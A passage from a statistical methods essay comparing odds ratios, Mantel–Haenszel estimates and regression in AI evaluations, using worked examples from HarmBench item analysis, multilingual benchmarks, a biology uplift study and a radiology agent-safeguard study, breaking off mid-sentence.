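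Narrower bands would reduce this bias. Allen and Donoghue (1992), in *"Thin" Versus "Thick" in the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure for Detecting DIF*, used simulations to compare matching on every total score with matching on pooled scores. But a HarmBench score can take hundreds of values and there are only 32 models, so if each score had its own stratum, many strata would contain a single model and contribute nothing. Even with three bands, each band averages only seven OpenAI models and fewer than four Anthropic models.

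Even exact matching on total scores would not solve every problem. *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?* (Zwick, 1989) recounts that Holland and Thayer showed that, under the Rasch model, an item with the same response curve in both groups satisfies the Mantel–Haenszel null hypothesis. The Rasch model assumes that all items have the same discrimination, which may not be true of HarmBench items.

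The simulated cutoffs partly protect against the effects of coarse bands. If the simulated models keep the real models' abilities and developers, any imbalance within a band also inflates the simulated odds ratios, which raises the cutoff and keeps false flags rare. However, the estimated odds ratios remain biased, and real differences become harder to detect.

The regression needs no bands because it assumes that the log-odds rise in a straight line with ability. It can therefore use models that have no counterpart of similar ability in the other group, whereas a band with only one group contributes nothing to the Mantel–Haenszel estimate. But if the assumed shape is wrong, the error can bias γ. For example, if even the weakest models pass an item 30% of the time, the true curve has a floor that a straight line cannot reproduce. A developer with many models near that floor may then appear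 to have an advantage on the item.

The single-score analysis may have such a problem. Stewart and colleagues compared models by log-loss, a measure of prediction error. With one ability score, the version that allows a floor had a log-loss of 0.322 on held-out responses, compared with 0.470 without a floor.

But part of that gap looks like a fitting problem. An even simpler version, in which all items have the same discrimination, had a log-loss of 0.330. It is a special case of the version that had 0.470, so a maximum-likelihood fit of the larger version could not fit the training data worse. The published fit statistics imply that the larger version did fit worse, by a wide margin. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested a fitting method from the same software package, py-irt, on other benchmarks and found that it pushed the discriminations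 toward zero in models of this kind. If the single ability score comes from the poorly fitting version, the matching and the simulated cutoffs are both doubtful, and some of the 13 and 17 flags may be artifacts.

The regression also differs in using a ridge penalty. OpenAI's models pass 86.6% of items on average and Anthropic's pass 88.9%, so on a typical item about three OpenAI models and one Anthropic model fail. Odds ratios from such small counts are often extreme by chance, in both simulated and real data, which raises the Mantel–Haenszel cutoff. The penalty shrinks extreme coefficients in both, which lowers the regression's cutoff. This could explain why the regression flags slightly more items (17 versus 13), although a difference that small may mean little. If the penalty also shrinks the ability coefficient β, the regression adjusts too little for ability, and γ includes some of the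 remaining ability difference.

Finally, the two methods can average an effect differently when it changes with ability. Suppose OpenAI's models pass an item more often than Anthropic's at low ability and less often at high ability. Mantel–Haenszel gives little weight to a band with few models from either developer, while the regression fits one γ to all the models. Both may find almost no effect. Adding the interaction δ to the regression could reveal the reversal, but estimating it takes far more than 32 models. In simulations by Cichrová and colleagues with 100 to 10,000 people per group, logistic regression missed 47% of the items whose effect changed with ability and 24% of those with a constant effect.

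### The effect depends on what is adjusted for

The choice of score affected the number of flags far more than the choice of method did. With the single score, the two methods differed by four flags. Replacing that score with three scores reduced the Mantel–Haenszel count by 12 and the logistic regression count by 15.

The likely reason is that HarmBench combines different behaviors. It has 199 standard items, 99 contextual items, and 100 copyright items, which ask for protected text. Whether a model reproduces song lyrics depends partly on whether it memorized them, which has little to do with recognizing a dangerous request. Ability on copyright items correlates only 0.45 with ability on standard items and 0.60 with ability on contextual items. Using three abilities instead of one reduced the log-loss to 0.258, well below that of the best single-ability version.

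The choice of matching score can change the result. In an invented example, half of a benchmark's items concern copyright and half concern violence. Developer A's models pass 90% of the copyright items and 70% of the violence items, and developer B's models do the reverse, so all the models score 80% overall. When models are matched on that score, A's models have 3.9 times the odds of B's models of passing a copyright item, and every item shows DIF. If each developer has models at several levels of copyright ability, an evaluator can instead compare models with equal copyright scores. The odds ratio on each copyright item could then be 1.

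Matching on the copyright score removes A's 20-point advantage on copyright items from the comparison, because the score already includes it, but the advantage is still real. Stewart and colleagues warn that their narrower scores come from the same items they are testing and may absorb real differences between developers. The drop from 13 flags to 1 therefore does not show that OpenAI and Anthropic models refuse the same things.

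An ability score also depends partly on how the developer trained the model. It would therefore be a poor covariate for estimating how the choice of developer affects safety, by Simpson's rule against stratifying by effects of the treatment. DIF analysis is only meant to find items that behave differently from the rest of the test, so its odds ratios do not measure the total effect of choosing one developer over another.

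Item effects of this kind can still change rankings. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied five model families, including Llama and Qwen, on five benchmarks. They adjusted for 8 to 128 dimensions of ability, depending on the benchmark, and kept the half of the items on which the families then differed least. On four of the benchmarks, scoring models only on these items changed the order of 31% to 47% of the pairs from different families that were within one percentage point of each other on the full benchmark.

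Any shorter test reverses some near ties, so Zheng and Yang also drew random halves with the same mix of topics and difficulty. On four benchmarks, the share of pairs reversed was 17 to 29 percentage points higher for the selected halves than for the typical random half. On the fifth, WinoGrande, it was no higher. The overall rankings changed little, and no family gained consistently across benchmarks. Zheng and Yang caution that their item effects also depend on how they adjusted for ability.

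### A large overall difference with no flagged items

Stewart and colleagues also compared 48 closed models with 33 open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download.

| Comparison | Mean pass rates | Odds ratio of the means | Mantel–Haenszel flags, single score | Logistic flags, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed and open models | 77.6% and 50.7% | 3.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 88.9% and 86.6% | 1.2 | 13 | 17 |

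Closed models passed far more items, yet neither method flagged an item under any of the three matchings. Both can be true because an advantage spread evenly over the items raises the ability score, which the analysis holds constant. The gap of 27 percentage points is the relevant figure for someone choosing between a closed and an open model from this pool without knowing their scores, but once a model's score is known, whether it is closed adds little information about any one item.

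It may still add some. With the looser cutoff and the single score, Mantel–Haenszel finds a difference between closed and open models on 41 items, and the regression finds one on 51. About 20 would again be expected by chance.

OpenAI and Anthropic show the opposite pattern, with similar averages but several flagged items. That result applies only to this pool of models, which Stewart and colleagues describe as a convenience sample. Models from one developer are not independent because they share training methods. Anthropic's 11 entries include Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 twice each, with and without extended thinking, and OpenAI's 21 include three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The simulations treat all of these as separate models whose responses are independent once ability is known, so the cutoffs may be too low and too many items may be flagged. A different grading method or pass threshold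 could also change which items are flagged.

### The same items in different languages

Dhar and colleagues used the language versions of a benchmark as the groups. They tested 102 models on the 250 mathematics problems of MGSM in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 questions from Global MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, in seven languages. This approximates a situation in which users of an AI service ask the same questions in different languages.

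Models do worse overall in some languages, so Dhar and colleagues needed a common scale before they could compare individual items across languages. For each language, they estimated every item's difficulty with the Rasch model. They chose as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages, and used these to align each language's scale with the English one. An item shows DIF if, after this alignment, its difficulty differs significantly from its difficulty in English.

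| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested items with DIF, average over languages | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Lowest and highest language | 34% and 63% | 21% and 69% |
| Average size of the shift, in log-odds | 1.14 | 1.50 |
| The same shift as an odds ratio | 3.1 | 4.5 |

Swahili had the highest share on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM. In the Rasch model, a shift in difficulty changes the log-odds of a right answer by the same amount for every model, so it converts directly into an odds ratio. For a model that would otherwise have an even chance of a right answer, the average shift changes that chance by roughly 22 percentage points across both benchmarks, and by about 38 points for items with significant DIF.

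The percentages exclude the anchors, which are the most stable items by design. For MGSM, 48.3% of the 187 tested items is about 90 items, or 36% of the full set. The average shifts are also somewhat too large, because random error in the estimated difficulties adds to their absolute size. All the models have fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger models may perform better in languages such as Swahili.

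Even so, one odds ratio for Swahili against English would describe few of these items well. It would combine anchors that shift little beyond the overall language gap with items that shift a lot, and its value would depend on how many of each the benchmark contains. Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing the affected items. Retranslation makes sense if the Swahili wording is at fault. But if the models have trouble with certain questions in Swahili even in a good translation, removing those questions would make the odds ratios more uniform while hiding a problem that Swahili speakers would still encounter.

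## A human study of AI assistance whose benchmarks disagree

Effects can differ between benchmarks as well as between items within a benchmark. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured how much language models help novices on eight sets of difficult biology tasks. The researchers, mostly from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, compared novices who could use several models with novices who had only internet search. Their headline result is that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate". That figure is almost certainly an odds ratio. On one of the eight task sets, novices with models scored slightly lower than those with only internet search.

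### Two cohorts with different designs

Ten people from a non-STEM cohort answered the questions in six of the task sets over two months. Each person alternated between the arms from task to task, so differences in ability largely cancel out of the comparison. The other 47 participants had STEM backgrounds and knew Python. They worked on the two sets of coding and agentic tasks, usually one task each, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one arm.

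The six question sets contain 206 questions, and the two coding sets contain four tasks. Zhang and colleagues list two participants per question for most question sets and 15 per coding task. These numbers presumably cover both arms, since 15 participants on each of four tasks makes 60 submissions from 47 people. Most questions would then have one answer in each arm. Humanity's Last Exam, a test that covers many subjects, had one participant per question, so the two arms answered different questions and an analysis stratified by question could not use their answers.

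By this count, the ten non-STEM participants gave 394 answers, about 39 each. The results on the question sets therefore describe these ten people better than novices in general. The study also alternated the arms instead of randomizing them. Participants picked tasks from a shared list, so someone who knew which arm came next could have chosen a task to suit it, although a rule that sent everyone to the least-completed task set limited the choice.

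### An odds ratio that reads like a risk ratio

Zhang and colleagues give a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87 and label it an odds-ratio interval. They also report that access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, "after adjusting for variability", which is a ratio of about 3.4. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise 5% to 18.0%, a risk ratio of 3.6. A risk ratio of 4.16 would raise it to 20.8%, which fits "over 17%" less well. So if the adjusted accuracies are right, novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate as those without. With the baseline fixed at 5%, the odds-ratio interval converts to a risk-ratio interval of about 2.4 to 5.3.

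An odds ratio equals the risk ratio multiplied by a second ratio:

odds ratio = (p₁/p₀) × (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁),

where p₁ is the success rate with models and p₀ the rate without them. The second ratio compares the two arms' failure rates. When successes are rare, nearly everyone fails in both arms and the second ratio is close to 1. Here it is 0.95/0.82, or 1.16. As successes become common, failures in the better arm run out and the second ratio grows. The same odds ratio of 4.16 then corresponds to an ever smaller risk ratio.

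| Accuracy without models | Accuracy with models | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 |
| 10% | 32% | 3.2 |
| 20% | 51% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 94% | 1.2 |

*Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) describes an arthritis trial with nearly the same odds ratio, 4.0, in which 59% of treated patients and 26% of the placebo group improved. The risk ratio was only 2.2. In a more extreme case, 11 of 14 doctors made a dosing error with one kind of drug label and 3 of 14 with another, so the odds ratio was 13.4 and the risk ratio 3.7.

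Knol and colleagues checked 193 trials from 2008 that had a binary main outcome. Twenty-four reported an odds ratio for that outcome, and in five of these the odds ratio was at least the square of the risk ratio (8 instead of 2, for example). None of the 24 explicitly called the odds ratio a ratio of risks or warned readers against interpreting it as one. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* points out that readers tend to make this mistake on their own. In one well-known case that Knol and colleagues recount, a study of heart patients found an odds ratio of 0.6 for referring Black patients, compared with white patients, for a diagnostic procedure. A newspaper reported that Black patients were 40% less likely to be referred, when the true figure was 7%.

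The phrase "4.16× more accurate" could lead readers to make the same mistake, and the paper's abstract gives the interval without labelling it. Knol and colleagues recommend reporting risk ratios from trials, using regressions that estimate them directly if the analysis needs adjustment. The Mantel–Haenszel method also has a risk-ratio version, which Vanderbeek, Ross and colleagues use for clinical trials in *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Binary Outcomes Using Stratification* (2022). Putting the two accuracies in the uplift study's headline would have prevented the confusion.

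### The unstated model behind the 4.16

Zhang and colleagues do not say which statistical model produced the 4.16, and Scale AI's summary of the study also omits this. It could be a Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio over the eight task sets, a logistic regression with a term for each task set, a mixed model with random effects for people and questions, or the odds ratio from a single table combining all the task sets. These methods would weight the task sets differently, and only some would account for the same ten people answering most of the questions.

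The usual interval is symmetric around the estimate on the log scale, but the published one is centered on 4.25 instead of the estimate of 4.16. This is weak evidence that the interval came from resampling, simulation or a likelihood-based method.

The adjusted accuracies show a larger discrepancy. In the text, the mean scores of novices with models are between 0.25 and 0.43 on five of the six question sets. Even if everyone had scored zero on the sixth, World Class Biology, the average over all 206 questions would be 29%, so an adjusted accuracy near 17% is hard to explain as an ordinary average. It could reflect a stricter definition of accuracy, or a logistic mixed model whose predictions apply to a typical person and a typical question.

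### From a mixed model to an average probability

Suppose the log-odds of a right answer vary across questions with a standard deviation of 2, and accuracy on a typical question rises from 5% to 18%, an odds ratio of 4.16. Because accuracy on a typical question is already close to zero, much harder questions can lower the average only slightly, while much easier ones can raise it a lot. Calculating the average means converting the log-odds to a probability at every level of difficulty and then averaging the probabilities.

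| | Without models | With models | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical question | 5.0% | 18.0% | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Average over questions | 13.4% | 28.3% | 2.1 | 2.5 |

The standard deviation of 2 is invented, so the second row is not an estimate for the study. It does show that "accuracy rises from 5% to 18%" can be true of a typical question while average accuracy roughly doubles. This is non-collapsibility again, with random effects in place of strata. A reader who wants to know how many questions novices get right needs the average accuracy, which is the kind of figure in the second row.

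Zhang and colleagues describe this kind of averaging, but only for their analysis of the notes that participants wrote while working. Language models labeled the notes for features such as confidence, frustration or the correction of a major error. For each yes-or-no label, the main analysis was a logistic mixed model with a separate log-odds for every combination of arm and task set, plus random effects for people and questions. They then simulated the random effects, converted the log-odds to probabilities and averaged the probabilities, so the difference between the arms is a risk difference. They weighted questions equally within each task set, then weighted the task sets equally regardless of size. They computed intervals from 2,000 random draws of the model's coefficients.

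This method is sound when the mixed model fits well, but some of the results look strange. According to the mixed model, access to language models raised the share of responses that express feeling overwhelmed by 39.5 percentage points (4.9 to 71.6). In the raw data, only 10.4% of participants with access to language models ever expressed this, compared with 20.6% in the control arm. Zhang and colleagues warn that the raw table is not meant for comparing the arms, and its percentages count participants rather than responses. Still, both results can be right only if a few overwhelmed participants wrote a large part of the responses.

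The random effects may be responsible. The statistical model lets the effect of having language models vary from person to person, which adds variation to one arm only. Suppose a feature appears in 4.7% of a typical person's notes in both arms. If the personal effect has a standard deviation of 4 on the log-odds scale, the average in the arm with language models is 25%. The increase is real if people do vary this much, but estimates of this variation from a few people are unreliable. An evaluator should therefore print the raw proportions of responses next to the statistical model's averages.

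### Task sets that disagree

Zhang and colleagues report mean scores for both arms on three of the task sets and on Fragment, a coding task from a fourth set. The last three columns follow from those means.

| Task set | Mean score without models | Mean score with models | Difference (points) | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 22.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
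| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 30.9 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Fragment | 0.167 | 0.778 | 61.1 | 4.7 | 17.5 |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | −4.8 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

These odds ratios are rough because not every score is a proportion of right answers. Graders marked Long-Form Virology against a rubric, so 0.582 is an average share of the available credit. A share of credit is not the probability of an event, so an analyst who wanted a true odds ratio would first have to choose a passing score. The means for the two tests in the top rows are presumably proportions of questions answered exactly right, since the paper measures partial correctness separately.

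The mean scores on the Fragment coding task match 1 success among 6 participants in one arm and 7 among 9 in the other, which add up to the 15 participants listed for each coding task. If those are the counts, the odds ratio of 17.5 has a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 250. The study also included two other coding tasks, and on one of them nobody in either arm scored.

Fragment has by far the largest odds ratio, but the Virology Capabilities Test has the largest risk ratio. *Distributional interaction* warns that odds ratios can suggest that effects differ between groups even when the risk ratios are the same, because the outcome is more common in one group. Much of the gap between the odds ratios of 6.1 and 17.5 arises this way, since the corresponding risk ratios are 4.0 and 4.7.

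The reversal on Long-Form Virology remains on any scale. The difference is small and not statistically significant, but it is far from the gains on the other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it arose because they gave both arms a published paper, so no one had to search for the main source. Participants also came from the STEM cohort and worked for up to 13 hours, and one such task set is not enough to separate these possible explanations.

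### What the two methods average when effects differ

When the strata have different odds ratios, each method still converges on a definite number as the data grow. For Mantel–Haenszel, it is the average of the strata's odds ratios with the long-run values of the weights bc/n, which follow from Tan's estimating equation:

weight = (N₁N₀/N) × p₀(1 − p₁),

where N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of answers in the two arms and N is their sum. The first part depends only on the sizes of the arms. The second is the probability that a novice without models succeeds and a novice with models fails.

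*A Note on the Mantel-Haenszel Estimators* (2016) examines this convergence both for a few large strata and for many small ones. The Mantel–Haenszel risk ratio is often close to the standardized one. In the paper's example of a cancer drug with risk ratios of 0.91 and 0.67 in two groups of patients, the two estimates were 0.830 and 0.832, respectively. Odds ratios have no such general guarantee because they are non-collapsible, as *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (2016) shows with a counterexample.

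A benchmark's Mantel–Haenszel weight can be much larger than its share of the answers. Suppose the four pairs of means above were success rates, with 60 answers per arm on the Virology Capabilities Test, 40 per arm on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and 15 participants in total on each of the other two. Long-Form Virology would supply 15 of the 230 answers, or 7%, but would get 29% of the weight. This is because control participants do well there and participants with models often fail, and both increase the second part of the weight. The pooled odds ratio would be 5.3, or 7.2 without those 15 answers.

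Logistic regression with one term for the arm has no such simple formula, but its estimate is closer to an average of the strata's log odds ratios, with the most weight on those estimated most precisely. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (2020) describes this estimate as closely related to a geometric mean of individual odds ratios. In the thought experiment above, the regression would give 5.5.

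A smaller invented example shows the difference between the methods. Each arm answers 100 prompts in each of two task sets. On task set A, access to models raises the success rate from 20% to 80%, an odds ratio of 16. On task set B, it lowers the rate from 60% to 40%, an odds ratio of 0.44.

For the Mantel–Haenszel estimate, task set A has ad = 80 × 80 = 6,400 and bc = 20 × 20 = 400. Task set B has ad = 40 × 40 = 1,600 and bc = 60 × 60 = 3,600. The totals n are equal and cancel, so the pooled odds ratio is 8,000/4,000 = 2.0. Task set A gets 10% of the weight because few people in it succeed without models and few fail with them.

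Half of all answers are right in A, and half in B, so the regression's fitted rates must be the same in both. With models, participants gave 80 + 40 = 120 right answers to 200 prompts. The fitted number of right answers must match that total, so the fitted rate is 60% with models and, by the same reasoning, 40% without them. The odds ratio is (60 × 60)/(40 × 40), or 2.25.

Now keep every success rate the same and change only the number of prompts.

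| Prompts per arm in A | Prompts per arm in B | Mantel–Haenszel | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 200 | 100 | 3.27 | 4.00 |
| 100 | 200 | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The two methods' estimates differ by up to about a fifth, but changing the number of prompts affects both far more. In the last row, both estimates imply that access to models reduces the odds of success, although the models and the people are the same in every row. An evaluator who writes more prompts of type B, perhaps because they are easy to write, would reverse the conclusion.

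Linear regression has a related problem. *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"* (2024) explains that when effects differ between strata, a regression without interactions generally does not weight the strata by their shares of the population. It describes this as a natural result of fitting one effect where there are several.

### Letting the effect vary

A homogeneity test can show that effects differ but not what to report instead. One option is to give each task set its own effect, through an interaction between arm and task set:

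log(p/(1 − p)) = αₖ + βₖx,

where x is 1 with models and 0 without them. With no other terms in the regression, this reproduces the separate odds ratios. Its advantage is that the analyst can then average them with openly stated weights. In the invented example, giving A and B equal weight on the log scale yields an odds ratio of 2.67 in every row of the table, however many prompts each set contains.

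Estimating eight separate effects reduces precision, because each effect needs an adequate sample and some of the uplift study's samples are very small. If the effects were averaged with equal weights, a coding task with an interval from 1.2 to 250 would count as much as a test with 60 questions and add far more error. Even the direction of an interaction can depend on the scale, as it does between the Virology Capabilities Test and Fragment.

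A compromise is to treat the effects βₖ as draws from a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ. This random effect of the arm produces partial pooling, which moves each task set's estimate toward the mean, and further if the estimate is imprecise. Partial pooling multiplies the estimate's distance from the mean by τ²/(τ² + s²), where s is the standard error of the task set's own log odds ratio.

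*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) supports this approach with a simulation of two models on three tasks, which had 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. A bootstrap interval for the difference in average accuracy ran from −0.059 to 0.0097, which included zero despite a real difference because the smallest task was so noisy. A hierarchical model with prior information about how the tasks relate reduced that noise.

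With an assumed mean odds ratio of 4.16 and τ of 0.8, shrinkage would reduce the uplift study's Fragment odds ratio from 17.5 to about 6.0, which seems sensible for a result from 15 people. But if the Long-Form Virology scores were success rates, it would also raise their odds ratio from 0.82 to about 2.3, turning a slight disadvantage into a clear benefit. Shrinkage treats the task sets as interchangeable before seeing the data, which is hard to defend for a task set known to differ from the others because the key paper was already supplied.

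Eight task sets are also too few to estimate τ precisely. Even if all eight log odds ratios were known exactly, a 95% interval for τ would run from about 0.66 to 2.04 times its estimate. The value of τ matters because at τ = 0.8, the odds ratios of 95% of comparable task sets would lie between about 0.9 and 20. That range is more useful than the average of 4.16 to someone with a new kind of task.

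Adding questions to the existing task sets would not narrow this interval. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which models nine benchmarks of AI agents jointly, distinguishes error that averages out with more tasks from differences that average out only with more benchmarks. With eight task sets and τ = 0.8, the standard error of the mean log odds ratio cannot fall below 0.8/√8, or 0.28, and the interval around 4.16 would be at least 2.4 to 7.2. The published interval is narrower, so either the effects vary less than assumed here or the interval describes only these eight task sets.

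*Agent Evaluation Reliability* also cautions that prior assumptions can yield an estimate for a comparison that the data barely support, but cannot connect parts of a data set that have nothing in common. This applies to the uplift study, whose two cohorts shared neither people nor tasks. A hierarchical model could estimate how much the ten non-STEM participants would have gained on the coding tasks, but that estimate would come from the model's assumptions.

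The remaining option is to report each task set separately, which needs no assumption about how the effects relate. Zhang and colleagues do this in a chart and state that novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. However, this approach gives no single headline number, and readers may remember only the most dramatic result. If the eight intervals were independent, there would also be a 34% chance that at least one missed its true value.

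With eight task sets, it still seems best to report each one separately, because both rates and their uncertainty fit in a table of eight rows. A partially pooled mean can appear below the table if it includes the range expected for a new task set. Interactions are most useful for testing a difference that the researchers predicted, such as a smaller benefit when both arms receive the key source. Testing that prediction would require running the same task with and without the source in both arms.

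## Radiology agents and the average risk difference

When effects vary between strata, an average risk difference is easier to interpret than a pooled odds ratio because it is still an average of the differences in the strata. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) used one in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* to measure how well safeguards keep language-model agents from writing false information into medical records.

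### Six agents and three levels of safeguard

The agents worked in a simulated radiology department with invented patients. They searched the records with software tools and then wrote one of three documents: a summary of who had been told about a finding, the radiology section of a draft for a tumor board (a meeting that plans cancer treatment), or a status update on a recommended follow-up. Each type of document had 16 base scenarios, for a total of 48. Every scenario had a clean version, and 43 also had a version with a plausible but misleading statement, such as a transfer letter that puts a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

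Each agent attempted all 91 versions under three configurations, for a total of 1,638 episodes:

- With permissions only, the system makes basic checks, such as whether the agent may write to the record.
- The second configuration adds 11 fixed rules. One requires that a cited report exist and belong to the right patient and examination.
- The third also has a language model, Gemma-4-31B, compare each proposed entry with the sources.

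An agent whose entry is blocked receives the reason and may revise the entry twice. The main outcome is whether an episode contains at least one high-severity error, meaning one that could immediately affect the patient's care. A program without a language model scored the episodes against reference answers that three radiologists had agreed on.

| Agent | Permissions only | Rules | Rules and checker | Total change (points) |
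|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 6.2% | −1.0 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 16.7% | 15.6% | 14.6% | −2.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 27.1% | 21.9% | 14.6% | −12.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 20.8% | 15.6% | 11.5% | −9.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21.9% | 21.9% | 17.7% | −4.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.9% | 17.7% | 14.6% | −8.3 |
| Average | 19.4% | 16.7% | 13.2% | −6.2 |

For the pooled figures, Eminovic and colleagues averaged the outcomes within each scenario, first over its versions and then over the six agents. They then took the difference between two configurations in each scenario and computed a confidence interval from the spread of these 48 differences. The rules changed the error rate by −2.8 percentage points (95% interval −6.1 to 0.5), and adding the checker changed it by a further −3.5 points (−6.3 to −0.7). Together they changed it by −6.2 points (−9.5 to −3.0), or about six fewer episodes with a high-severity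 error per hundred.

The evidence for the rules alone is weak, although the paper's discussion credits the rules and the checker with about three points each. The pooled analysis was also exploratory. The planned analysis was done separately for each agent, and every agent's interval for each step included zero.

Eminovic and colleagues state that the pooled figures describe "the average across the six tested agents, not LLM agents in general". The intervals allow for chance in the choice of scenarios but treat the agents as fixed. The total reduction would be 5.0 points without GLM-5.3 and 7.3 points without Claude Sonnet 5.5. If the six agents were a random sample from a larger pool, the spread of their total changes would give a rough interval of −11.0 to −1.5 points for the pool's average. Even this interval is optimistic, because the agents were not chosen at random.

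### Odds ratios from generalized estimating equations

The study also reports odds ratios of 0.79 (0.65 to 0.96) for the rules and 0.74 (0.58 to 0.94) for adding the checker. These come from generalized estimating equations (GEE), which Liang and Zeger introduced in 1986 (*Minimum number of clusters and comparison of analysis methods*). GEE uses the same log-odds formula as logistic regression but allows observations in the same cluster to be correlated. Here a cluster is all the episodes from one scenario. Each scenario has 36 episodes, or 18 if it has no misleading version.

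The analyst first chooses a working correlation, which is a guess at how observations within a cluster are related. Eminovic and colleagues chose an exchangeable one, which assumes the same correlation between any two episodes of a scenario. The coefficients then solve

Σ DᵢᵀVᵢ⁻¹(yᵢ − μᵢ) = 0,

where yᵢ holds the outcomes in cluster i and μᵢ the fitted probabilities. Dᵢ describes how the fitted probabilities respond to the coefficients, and Vᵢ is the covariance that the working correlation implies. With a working correlation of zero, these are the equations of ordinary logistic regression, so the estimates are the same.

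The standard errors are still different, because GEE usually derives them from how much the terms of the sum actually vary between clusters. With enough clusters, these robust standard errors are right even if the working correlation is wrong. A more accurate working correlation mainly makes the estimate more precise.

A GEE odds ratio is marginal over the clusters. *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design* notes that it is therefore closer to 1 than the cluster-specific odds ratio from a regression with random intercepts. Karlson and Jann's approximation also applies here. In the form that *Correcting for a Baseline Difference in Group Comparisons on a Binary Outcome* gives, the cluster-specific log odds ratio is about √(1 + σ²/2.89) times the marginal one, where σ² is the variance of the intercepts.

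The radiology scenarios vary widely in difficulty. With permissions only, no agent made a high-severity error on 21 of them, and all six agents made one on three others. If σ were 2, a value chosen only for illustration, the averaged odds ratio of 0.79 would correspond to an odds ratio of about 0.70 within a scenario. The regression also has terms for the agent and for the misleading versions, so its odds ratios are marginal over scenarios but conditional on those two factors.

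For the rules, the odds-ratio interval excludes 1 while the risk-difference interval includes 0, partly because the two estimates weight the episodes differently. The odds ratio of 0.79 is the geometric mean of 0.73 in clean versions and 0.86 in misleading ones. The risk difference counts each scenario once, so the five scenarios without a misleading version put all their weight on the clean one. The rules lowered the error rate by about 3.5 points in clean versions and 3.4 in misleading ones. The pooled reduction of 2.8 can be smaller than both because the five scenarios without a misleading version all concern follow-ups. When the researchers analyzed misleading versions alone, they gave the other 11 follow-up scenarios a third of the weight, more than those versions have in the overall average.

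Eminovic and colleagues added an interaction between configuration and agent to the GEE to test whether the effect differed by agent. This added ten coefficients, two for each of five agents, with the sixth as the reference. The chi-square statistic was 10.10 (p = 0.43), almost exactly the average of 10 expected if the effect were the same for every agent. They conclude that it remains unclear whether the effect differs, because the effect was too small to estimate reliably for individual agents.

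The test also concerns odds ratios, while the main results are risk differences. Multiplying the two odds ratios gives 0.58 for both safeguards together. If that ratio held for every agent, the safeguards would lower the error rate by 2.9 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and by 9.3 points for GLM-5.3, because their starting rates differ. The agents can therefore benefit by different amounts in percentage points even though the test detected no difference between them.

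*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), which studies how context affects whether language models can retrieve facts, also uses both scales. It reports a GEE odds ratio of 0.055 for correct answers with the full conversation history compared with a fresh context, and it analyzes rates and paired risk differences.

### The Mantel–Haenszel risk difference

The Mantel–Haenszel method has a version for risk differences, which Greenland and Robins proposed in 1985. If dₖ is the difference between the arms' rates in stratum k, the estimate is

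Σwₖdₖ / Σwₖ, with wₖ = n₁ₖn₀ₖ/nₖ,

where n₁ₖ and n₀ₖ are the numbers of tests in the two arms and nₖ is their sum. A stratum with 50 tests in each arm has a weight of 25, while one with 90 and 10 has a weight of 9, because its difference is less precise. Unlike the weights for the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, these do not depend on the outcomes. Long-Form Virology, which had 29% of the weight in the odds ratio of the biology thought experiment, would have only about 7% here, in line with its share of the answers.

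In the radiology data, each agent can serve as a stratum. Judging from the published percentages, high-severity errors occurred in 105 of the 546 episodes with permissions only and in 69 of the 546 with both safeguards. Each agent has 91 episodes per configuration, so all six weights are 45.5. The Mantel–Haenszel risk difference is therefore the plain average of the six differences, (69 − 105)/546, or −6.6 percentage points. The study reports −6.2 points because it weights scenarios equally instead of episodes.

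The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio for the same six tables is 0.60. The individual agents' odds ratios range from 0.45 to 0.85 and their risk differences from −1.1 to −12.1 points, so neither summary describes every agent. But the average risk difference of −6.6 points also equals the change in the overall error rate, from 19.2% to 12.6%, and would equal it however much the agents differed.

### The variance depends on the population

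Randomization allows the Mantel–Haenszel risk difference to be read as an estimate of the population's average risk difference, as Qiu and colleagues proved. If each participant has the same chance π of joining the first arm, the weight of a large stratum of size nₖ is close to π(1 − π)nₖ. The constant π(1 − π) cancels, so the weights are proportional to stratum size, and in a random sample the sizes reflect the strata's shares of the population. In small strata the split can be far from π by chance, so the proof also requires that effects do not vary too much among those strata and that a few strata do not dominate the variation.

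For fixed stratum sizes, the variance is

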